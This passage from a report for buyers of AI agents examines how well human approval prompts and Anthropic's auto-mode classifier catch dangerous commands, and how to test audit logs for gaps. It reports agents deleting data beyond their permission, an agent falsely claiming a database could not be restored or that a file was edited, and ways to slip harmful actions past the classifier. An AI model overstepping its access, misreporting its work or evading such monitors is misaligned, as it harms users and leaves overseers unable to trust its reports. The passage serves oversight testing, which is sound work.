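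The objection is weaker for requests that give an agent lasting access. A vendor benefits when users connect more accounts, allow every website or choose "always allow", because the agent can then finish more tasks without interruption. The vendor's interest in getting a yes is then much closer to that of a website asking to track somebody. The same would be true of an ordinary prompt to approve a hotel booking if the vendor earned a commission from the hotel.

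The objection also explains only why banners steered people toward accepting. People clicked through banners because they wanted to reach the page, and a traveller may approve an agent's requests in the same way to get a trip booked. Sites ignored some refusals because nobody had connected every part of the site to the consent tool. Similarly, an agent with several ways into the same calendar can keep using one of them after the user has refused access. A buyer who trusts the vendor's motives still has to find out whether people read the requests and whether the agent obeys a refusal.

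## Measuring whether an approval step catches dangerous actions

Most of the evidence on how people answer an agent's approval prompts comes from coding agents, which ask far more often than a travel-booking agent would. The Lisbon agent might ask twice, before buying the flight and before paying for the hotel. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

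### How approval becomes a habit

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes a shell command (a text instruction to the computer) that would delete some old files. The program that runs the agent shows the developer the command and waits for an answer before running it. The developer can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and choose "don't ask again".

Most commands are safe, so the developer soon learns that approving is nearly always right. Reading the hundredth prompt takes as much effort as reading the first, but hardly seems worthwhile. After many prompts, developers can fall into approving without reading, a habit called approval fatigue.

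In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent proposed.

Many users also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% of these rules as allowing any shell command and another 43% as allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

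Unclear prompts probably encourage this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear.

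### Why the approval rate proves little

Careful people could approve 97% of proposed commands, so that rate alone doesn't show that they are careless. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. Someone who refused only those 10 would approve 99.9% of the commands, whereas someone who approved 97% would refuse 300, which might include all 10 dangerous commands or none of them.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous. It suggests that people read the plans, but a developer may reject one because they prefer a different design. Such a rejection doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

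Measuring an approval step's catch rate requires a planted fault, as it does for a dashboard. Someone has to show people a command they should refuse and count how many refuse it.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic measured whether people catch dangerous commands at an approval step, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in its auto mode, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead.

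The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
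| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With so many testers, chance has little effect on the comparison. The 95% confidence intervals are 11.6% to 15.8% for the testers and 86.9% to 90.7% for the classifier.

The testers would have added very little as a second check. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers were less likely to refuse the commands the classifier missed (6 of 116, or 5%) than the ones it blocked (15%).

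The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all prompts for any reason, so testers late in a session may have barely been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

Even this prompt counts as genuine, since without it nobody would have had a chance to refuse the command. But it let through about six dangerous commands in every seven, and in practice some commands never produce a prompt at all. If D is the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts, a the share that produce a prompt and c the catch rate, the number that get through is

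D × (1 − a × c)

Suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions, and a quarter of them happen in sessions with prompts turned off. If users catch 13.6% of the rest, as the testers did, about 9 of the 10 get through. A classifier that checks all 10 and blocks 89% lets through about 1.

### Reasons for caution

Anthropic commissioned the experiment, makes the product that did well in it, and gains from interrupting people less. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes offered for review), though auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, because the keenest developers may have adopted it first. Vendors usually have to weigh safety against friction, but here the option that interrupted people less was also safer. That may well be true, though it is convenient enough for Anthropic that the details deserve a close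 look.

The testers weren't working on their own code, and a command that wipes a disk is much less alarming on a disposable machine. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful or convinced them that nothing bad would happen. It is also unclear how easily they could read shell commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but its chart, as independent developer Simon Willison quotes it in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), calls them developers.

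Anthropic's account leaves out the number of different dangerous commands. If there were only a few, the narrow interval around 89% is misleading, because it treats repeated trials of one command as separate evidence. The account also leaves out how many safe commands people refused and whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the people who had already got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, and fatigue would explain less of the decline.

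None of this seems likely to reverse the comparison. Even if developers were three times as vigilant on their own projects, they would catch only about 41% of such commands.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

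These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 in auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

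### A buyer's own test

An employer can avoid some of these problems by using Anthropic's method with its own developers as they work on their usual projects. At a random point in each session, the tester changes the text of one approval prompt to show a dangerous command but leaves the real command unchanged. As in the dashboard test, some developers should see a safe item instead, such as a harmless command that looks odd.

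If 30 developers see a dangerous command and 4 refuse it, the observed catch rate is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 30%. That is enough to reject a claim that developers catch half of such commands, and probably enough to decide against relying on them. The sample is too small to show whether they do better or worse than Anthropic's testers. A decline in the catch rate during the session would also be hard to detect, because only about 15 developers would see the command in each half.

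Comparing two prompts requires even larger groups. Suppose 4 of 30 developers refuse with the original prompt, and 8 of another 30 refuse with a redesigned one. Catches have doubled, but two equally good prompts would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. If 12 refuse with the redesigned prompt, that chance falls to about 4%. Estimating a catch rate of around 13% to within five percentage points would take about 175 people.

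The employer can't solve this problem by testing the same 30 people six times, because someone who has just approved a fake dangerous action will probably read the next few prompts more carefully.

### People who caught more

The testers' 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of these seven. The figure rises to about 68% without one of them, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people were happy to allow.

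The two figures aren't directly comparable, because buying a lounge pass is more a matter of taste than wiping a disk is. The conditions in Yan's study were also much easier. Yan described each action in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions. A traveller who gets two clear prompts on a trip is probably closer to Yan's participants than to a developer approving their fiftieth shell command. An employer buying an AI travel agent shouldn't assume a catch rate of either 13.6% or 60% without testing it.

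### What the automated approver misses

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files within the project without a check. Shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

The classifier has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first has blocked. In Anthropic's figures from March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of routine actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding the second stage cut blocks on routine actions to 0.4% but raised missed cases to 17%. The test included only 52 real cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted more misses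 in return for fewer unnecessary blocks, which may be reasonable, but customers should know about that choice.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests they wrote so that the user's goal was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. In 93 of the 253 cases where the agent changed something, it did so by editing a project file, which bypassed the classifier. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked, and it blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.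 The researchers say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% because they tested a different workload. They used the version available in April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

An approver that reads only the text of a command has difficulty catching harm that the text doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the second project's own instructions change what the command does. When the researchers hid harmful behaviour inside the programs that commands started, 62.7% of tasks still ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent. They used another company's model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so the figures are better evidence about the design than about the product.

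Their alternative is to run each command in an isolated copy of the project, show an automated approver what changed, and restore the copy if the approver blocks the command. With this system, only 7.8% of the tasks with hidden harm ended badly. Human approvers would probably also benefit from seeing effects instead of commands. This method doesn't work for payments or emails, because their effects happen outside the copy.

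The miss rates depend heavily on what the tester tries:

| Tester | What the classifier had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions on deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

Anthropic also had outside companies test resistance to attacks. Apollo Research found weaknesses that Anthropic then worked on, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with approvals off and no additional safeguards, on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so this test is mainly evidence about the models rather than auto mode. Neither company measured how well people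 review approval prompts.

### When software does the approving

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Other vendors have made similar changes. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode have at least one interruption.

Replacing the person with a classifier will probably prevent more harm than asking a tired developer to approve every command. But it doesn't make the person's oversight more genuine, because in most sessions the person no longer decides on any individual action. A vendor can fairly call the classifier a safeguard, but calling it human oversight would be misleading unless people still do something that changes the outcome.

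Users still have some control in auto mode. They can add rules about what the classifier must block, and they can interrupt the agent. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A buyer should therefore report how many harmful actions the whole system stops and, separately, how many users stop through these controls, because the system could score well even if users stopped none.

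The change may also affect who takes the blame. If the vendor's classifier approved a command, nobody can point to the developer's click on "Allow". The customer then has a better argument that the vendor shares responsibility, although the contract may rule this out.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This advice is somewhat at odds with an experiment in which people missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands. It makes sense if people review a few important actions more carefully than hundreds of routine ones. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

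### Whether approving wears people down

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing an agent's prompts does more than tire people. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who lets an agent write the code gets less practice writing it and gradually becomes worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

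Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest that agents could adapt to poor oversight. Companies use people's approvals as a sign of success when they evaluate and train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve anything that sounds fluent and confident, training may reward agents for confident summaries that people can skim, even if nobody intends it to. That would make careful review even less likely.

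Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that no screen can make up for a user's exhaustion or missing expertise.

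Their case is stronger on fatigue than on lasting damage. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people tiring during a session, but it can't show a loss of skill over months. Much of the evidence for long-term decline comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The training loop is possible, but they haven't shown that it occurs.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of experienced users. New users of Claude Code let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and argues that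 effective oversight doesn't require approving everything.

That is a sensible way to supervise an agent, but the data can't show that it works. The people who reached 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it. A model classified 32% of the interruptions as supplying missing technical information or a correction, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. It attributed others to the user already having enough help. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions people missed. Interrupting also comes too late to stop something like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

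### Asking less often about things that matter

Simply reducing the number of prompts may not help. For a second group of Yan's participants, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven that went too far, so a perfectly attentive person could have stopped every one. The participants refused 53.9% of those that went too far, no better than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

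A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their rules and refusals together stopped only about 40% of excessive actions. Every request for private information in the study was excessive, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. People in all three groups reported feeling in control. Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so its comparison with the other groups is not fully randomized.

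Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people give plans some thought. But the agent may later depart from the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing all its changes together, which lets people judge related actions side by side. This works for reversible edits, but not for payments that have already gone through.

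Another option is to require approval only for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions a day would need approval about twice a day. The estimate comes from a model that couldn't see much of the surrounding systems, and some customers' agents will take far more irreversible actions than others. The software also has to detect irreversible actions, which is difficult if the command only names a file.

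The remaining prompts need to show people what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a log with a screen that restated the user's intent and explained the combined consequence of the agent's actions. People who used the screen made fewer unsafe approvals, understood more and decided faster, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in unsafe approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed, and that software not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may just be tired. They also recommend separate options for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, because an agent refused permission to delete a folder with one command could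 otherwise try another.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest occasionally planting known errors to test reviewers who must still approve many actions, and giving reviewers a break or different work when they start missing the errors. They warn that managers could misuse the results for surveillance. An employer that disciplines staff for missed errors may teach them to refuse everything.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands and wants more independent testing. He would rather work out how to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This limits what an agent can do, but the protection doesn't depend on how alert the user is.

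## Checking whether an activity log is complete

Some harmful actions get past any approval step, and when a classifier does the approving, no one may have seen them. The audit log is then the best chance of finding out what the agent did. If the Lisbon traveller's employer discovers in March that it paid for two hotels in January, the log needs to contain both bookings. The employer also needs to know that an action missing from the log didn't happen, which is much harder to establish.

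### What an entry has to record

An entry for one of the two hotels might look like this:

| What to record | Example | What the employer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Booked a room | What the agent did |
| Target and result | Hotel near the venue, two nights, €178, confirmed | Which hotel it was, and whether the booking went through |
| Time | 14 January, 10:42:07 | Whether this booking came before or after the other one |
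| Authority used | Company card, through the traveller's account | Why the agent was able to pay |
| Who acted | The agent, on a task the traveller started | Whether the traveller booked one of the rooms by hand |
| Who approved | The traveller, at 10:41:52, with the text of the prompt | Whether anybody agreed to a second hotel |

A log can easily show the wrong actor, because an agent usually works through a person's account. If a booking site records only the traveller's name, nobody can tell later whether the traveller or the agent made a booking. Microsoft has a separate type of record for interactions with Copilot, its AI assistant. The record is meant to identify the user, the agent, the files or emails Copilot accessed, and whether it read, created or changed them.

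Recording the authority an agent used matters when the agent has more power than anyone intended. At PocketOS, the agent deleted a live database with a token meant for managing web domains, so a log entry that named only the user would not have shown the cause. The text of the confirmation prompt is also worth keeping, because a click on "Confirm" proves little if the prompt left out the dates.

### Why the agent's own account is not a log

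An agent's final message, such as "I've booked your hotel," may be wrong. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database, but he could.

A sample record in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* illustrates the problem. A user asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reports that it has updated the test file, but the only action in the record is reading that file. Anthropic probably shortened the example. Still, an investigator who found a real record like this couldn't tell whether the agent had changed anything.

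Log entries should come from the software that carries out the agent's actions or, better, from the service it acts on, such as a hotel's booking system. Even a full transcript of the agent's commands can leave out some of their effects. Anthropic warns that its transcripts of work on a user's computer cover what the user asked for and what the model returned, "not what occurred on the device". If the agent runs a program that deletes 40 files, the transcript should include the command and the program's printed output, but it may not name the files.

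### Making later changes detectable

Someone may also alter the log afterwards. Tamper-evident storage makes this detectable, often with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint is computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so altering one entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

A toy version calculates each entry's fingerprint by adding the price in euros to three times the previous fingerprint and keeping the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero.

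| Entry | Original fingerprint | If somebody changes the hotel price to €118 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, €214 | 214 | 214 |
| Hotel, €178 | 820 | 760 |
| Taxi, €35 | 495 | 315 |

If somebody changes the price but leaves the stored fingerprints alone, the second fingerprint no longer matches. A more careful forger could recalculate the whole chain, which would then look consistent but end in 315 instead of 495. The employer would notice only if it had kept the original 495 somewhere the forger couldn't reach, perhaps in a nightly email to its auditor. A vendor that holds both the log and the only copy of the fingerprints can rewrite both.

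This toy rule is easy to cheat. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to create a different entry with the same fingerprint.

But even a perfect chain can't show that the software failed to record an action. If the log had recorded only the flight and the taxi, the fingerprints would be 214 and 677, and every check would pass. A vendor's claim that its log is "tamper-proof" therefore doesn't mean the log is complete.

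### Logs that hospitals could switch off

American hospitals had audit logs long before anyone sold AI agents. By March 2013, the federal government had spent $13.5 billion paying hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, they had to use certified software, which had to include an audit log, but the rules didn't require them to keep the log running.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) surveyed the 864 hospitals that had received these payments by March 2012, and 95% replied. HHS OIG's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) gives these results:

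| What hospitals reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The log was running at all times | 96% |
| They could delete the log | 44% |
| They could switch it off | 33% |
| They could edit it | 11% |
| The log recorded when somebody switched it off | 61% |
| They analysed the log's data | 95% |

Hospitals said that only certain people, such as system administrators, could delete, edit or disable the log. That protects the log from a dishonest nurse but not from a dishonest administrator. At 39% of hospitals, the log didn't record being switched off, but some of those hospitals may have been unable to switch it off at all, so it is unclear how many could do so without leaving a record.

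HHS OIG didn't check the hospitals' answers, and there is some reason to doubt them. All four software vendors interviewed said that nobody could disable the logs in their products, although one added that a programmer could. The hospitals that said their logs could be disabled may have bought from other vendors, or either the hospitals or the vendors may have been wrong. HHS OIG could have settled this by trying to switch off a few logs.

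The 95% who said they analysed their logs were not necessarily looking for fraud, which was HHS OIG's concern. HHS OIG visited eight hospitals, and all eight used the log to protect privacy, for instance by checking whether staff had looked up a celebrity's records. None used it to look for fraud, such as duplicate claims or inflated bills. This may be because a hospital can get into trouble under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, when its staff snoop, whereas an inflated bill brings it money.

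Hospitals also said they had too few staff, too little training and no guides from vendors, and couldn't always interpret the data. Many logs lacked details an investigator would want. Only 44% recorded how information was entered in a patient's file, such as by typing or pasting, and 67% recorded the original author when one person made an entry on another's behalf. An agent working through an employee's account raises the same question of who wrote an entry.

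In 2013, HHS OIG recommended that the log run whenever the records system was in use, and the agencies responsible agreed. Federal Times (April 2016) reported that the department still hadn't fully carried out OIG's recommendations. In 2017, the records vendor eClinicalWorks settled a federal case alleging, among other things, that its certified software didn't accurately log users' actions.

### A file that Copilot read without a record

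On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was trying to generate entries in Microsoft 365's audit log to test a product when he noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and reported its contents without the log showing this. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that he could then make this happen by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used the same request to read confidential files without leaving the usual record.

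Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software flaws, partly because customers would get the fix automatically.

That reasoning makes sense for a flaw that stops doing harm once it is fixed, but a gap in a log can still mislead people after the fix because the old entries stay missing. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 might still wrongly conclude from its log that an employee never opened the file.

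Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* described a retest after the fix, in which Copilot summarised a document without linking to it. The audit record named the files Copilot had used. This is encouraging, but the retest covered a single request.

Nobody has published a count of the customers or files affected. Korman thought that any organisation using Copilot before 18 August probably had an incomplete log, since he had run into the problem by accident. He could no longer retrieve the original conversation. His post is the only report listed under *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database. Korman also learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

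### Four changes missing from Copilot Studio's log

Later that summer, researchers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found another gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, but which produced no entries:

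- changing how users sign in to an agent, including removing the need to sign in;
- changing the agent's connection to App Insights, a separate service that can record its conversations;
- sharing the agent with other people;
- publishing a new version of the agent.

Together, these gaps could hide a serious attack. Somebody with permission to edit an agent could remove its sign-in requirement, turn off conversation recording, publish the changed agent, and then question it anonymously from outside the company. The changes would leave no record. The conversations would leave none either, because Microsoft's ordinary log of Copilot interactions requires a signed-in user.

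The researchers found the gap by creating an agent, making these changes and checking the log for them. After 30 minutes the log contained two other events from the test. They waited 24 hours in case the missing entries were late, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of events.

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft fixed it by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change appeared in the log. By 13 November two of them, the changes to sign-in and to App Insights, were missing again. In later tests they appeared occasionally or not at all. Microsoft worked on another fix, but said in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. When Datadog published its findings on 10 March, the log was still recording the two changes unreliably.

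Microsoft may have been right that the log worked on its own systems, but Datadog followed the same procedure in October and November and got different results. A buyer therefore has to test the log in the account its own staff will use.

### Claude Cowork and its competitors

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, launched in January 2026. It can read, edit and delete files in folders the user connects to it. In February, Syracuse University said in *Claude Cowork* that it had disabled the agent for everybody, chiefly because Anthropic had said that Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, an interface that lets customers download records. Anthropic advised organisations that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

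This is now out of date. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, an announcement from 11 August 2026, made session transcripts available in beta to customers on its Enterprise plan. General release followed on 26 August, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). Whether Cowork's "audit log" covers its actions depends on which of three records a buyer means:

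| Record | Who can get it | What it contains | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance API transcripts (November 2026) | Enterprise customers that enable the API | Requests, replies, commands and text results | Activity on the user's computer that never reaches Anthropic |
| Audit log export (September 2026) | Enterprise customers | Events such as sign-ins, invitations and file uploads | No Cowork actions |
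| Event stream (November 2026) | Team and Enterprise customers that set it up | Tool calls, and whether the user approved or refused them or they ran automatically | File paths for individual actions, unless an administrator turns on extra detail |

The details come from Anthropic's documentation, including its list of audit log events and *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, which describes the event stream. People on individual plans get none of the three, as vendors often reserve logs for customers who pay more.

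A buyer who sees "audit logs" on a feature list could easily get the export, which Anthropic's *Compliance API* calls significantly narrower. The event stream is the most useful of the three for finding out who approved an action, but Anthropic says it doesn't replace audit logging for compliance. Sessions started on the web or a phone never include the extra detail.

A finding about whether a log is complete should include its date, because what the log captures can change. In mid-September, Harmonic Security warned that organisations using Anthropic's settings for health data captured no sessions from users' own computers. By the end of October, Anthropic said that it captured those organisations' Cowork sessions and made the most recent 30 days available.

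OpenAI's coverage is also uneven. OpenAI's *Governance* states that the company's Compliance API exports detailed activity logs for Codex, its coding agent. Customers can import records of Codex's tool calls, and of runs by agents built in ChatGPT workspaces, into Elastic's log-search software. This is an improvement on OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT agent, whose compliance logs left out individual actions. But in July 2026, OpenAI said its Atlas browser didn't send any logs to the Compliance API.

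These pages tell a buyer what each vendor intends to record. Microsoft's documentation listed the four changes in Copilot Studio too.

### Who notices a missing entry

Buyers don't complain about a missing log entry as they would about a payment nobody approved, because they can't notice the omission unless they already know about the action. In both Microsoft cases, someone outside the company found the gap by performing an action and then checking the log for it, though Korman wasn't looking for gaps.

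A vendor therefore loses little by leaving a gap that nobody knows about, and has more to lose by admitting it. Anthropic told customers what Cowork's logs left out, and Syracuse University, for one, kept the product switched off. Seven months after launch, Anthropic had filled much of the gap. Harmonic Security said the missing logs were what had held back regulated customers, so Anthropic had a clear commercial reason to add them, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

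A buyer can ask each vendor for a written list of actions its log doesn't record. A vendor that supplies a long list may be a better choice than one that says its log has no gaps, particularly if the latter can't explain how it checked.

### Comparing 300 actions with the log

The researchers' method is simple enough for a buyer to copy. It needs no panel of reviewers, unlike a test of dashboards or approval prompts, and software can do most of the checking.

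1. List every kind of action the agent can take, including changes to its own settings. Payments, permanent deletions, sharing outside the company and switching off the log all belong on the list.
2. Write a script of 300 actions for a test account, each with its own label, such as a file called "test-001". Vary the circumstances. Some requests should come from a phone or a scheduled task, and some should ask the agent not to link to its sources, which is how Korman exposed the Copilot gap.
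3. Keep a separate record of what happened, taken from the file server or the test payment account. If the agent never carried out action 212, the log is right not to show it as completed.
4. Wait for late entries. Datadog allowed 24 hours, while Anthropic says its transcripts typically appear within minutes.
5. Match each completed action to an entry in the copy of the log that the employer would use in an investigation. Count an entry as missing if it doesn't identify the target, the actor or anything else an investigator would need.

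The employer's own copy of the log can also be incomplete, because its software can lose entries. Anthropic warns that a program that fetches only the sessions updated since its last run can permanently miss one that the system was still processing. The solution is to overlap the time periods that successive runs cover and remove the duplicates.

Suppose all 300 actions appear. If the log omits a share q of actions at random, the chance of finding no omissions in n actions is

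(1 − q)ⁿ

If a log omits 1% of actions, the probability that a random sample of 300 actions will have no missing entries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An employer who finds none missing can therefore be 95% confident that the omission rate is below about 1%. If one entry is missing, that limit rises to about 1.6%. Even a rate just under 1% could mean nearly 100 missing entries a month for a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a month.

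### Rare actions and later updates

The calculation applies only to the mix of actions in the test, and real omissions are unlikely to be random. Copilot Studio's log, for example, missed particular kinds of change. If an action makes up one in every 1,000 that an agent takes, a random sample of 300 everyday actions has a 74% chance of missing it, so a log that never records that action could still get a perfect score. Rare actions are often the ones an investigator most needs to see, such as removing an agent's sign-in.

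It is better to choose the test actions by kind. If the employer tries each of 30 kinds of action ten times, it is certain to find any kind that the log always omits. A kind that the log omits half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being logged all ten times. But a kind omitted one time in ten has a 35% chance, so the most dangerous kinds need more attempts. If the log records all 60 attempts at one kind, the employer can be about 95% confident that the log omits that kind no more than about 5% of the time.

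A good result can also go out of date quickly. Copilot Studio's log passed Datadog's test in October 2025 and failed in November. Vendors can change a cloud service without the customer installing anything, so the employer may not know about an update. The employer could repeat the full test after every announced change and run one action of each kind every night. If an update stops the log from recording payments, the employer would find out the next day. If the log starts to miss half of them, there is a one-in-eight chance that it would still record the test payment on each of the first three nights.

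The employer should also check that somebody reads the log. It can add a duplicate hotel booking to the test account, include that account in the finance department's normal review, and see whether anyone asks about the duplicate.

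## Which customers get the controls, and on what terms

A vendor may offer a complete log but sell it only with a more expensive plan or leave it off by default. The best-documented precedent is Microsoft's email service, where in 2023 the log that exposed a major break-in was available only to customers with a premium licence.

### The log that exposed Storm-0558

In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, began reading Exchange Online customers' email. It used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has signed in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

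On 15 June, the State Department's security staff saw odd access to its mail systems that Microsoft hadn't noticed. The next day, a rule the staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule searched MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. The department had this log because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, which included a premium audit service. Customers without that service couldn't see the log.

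The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have looked normal. The staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft then found the other 21 organisations. So the premium log was genuine, but it worked only because somebody had written a rule for it and somebody else followed up the alert.

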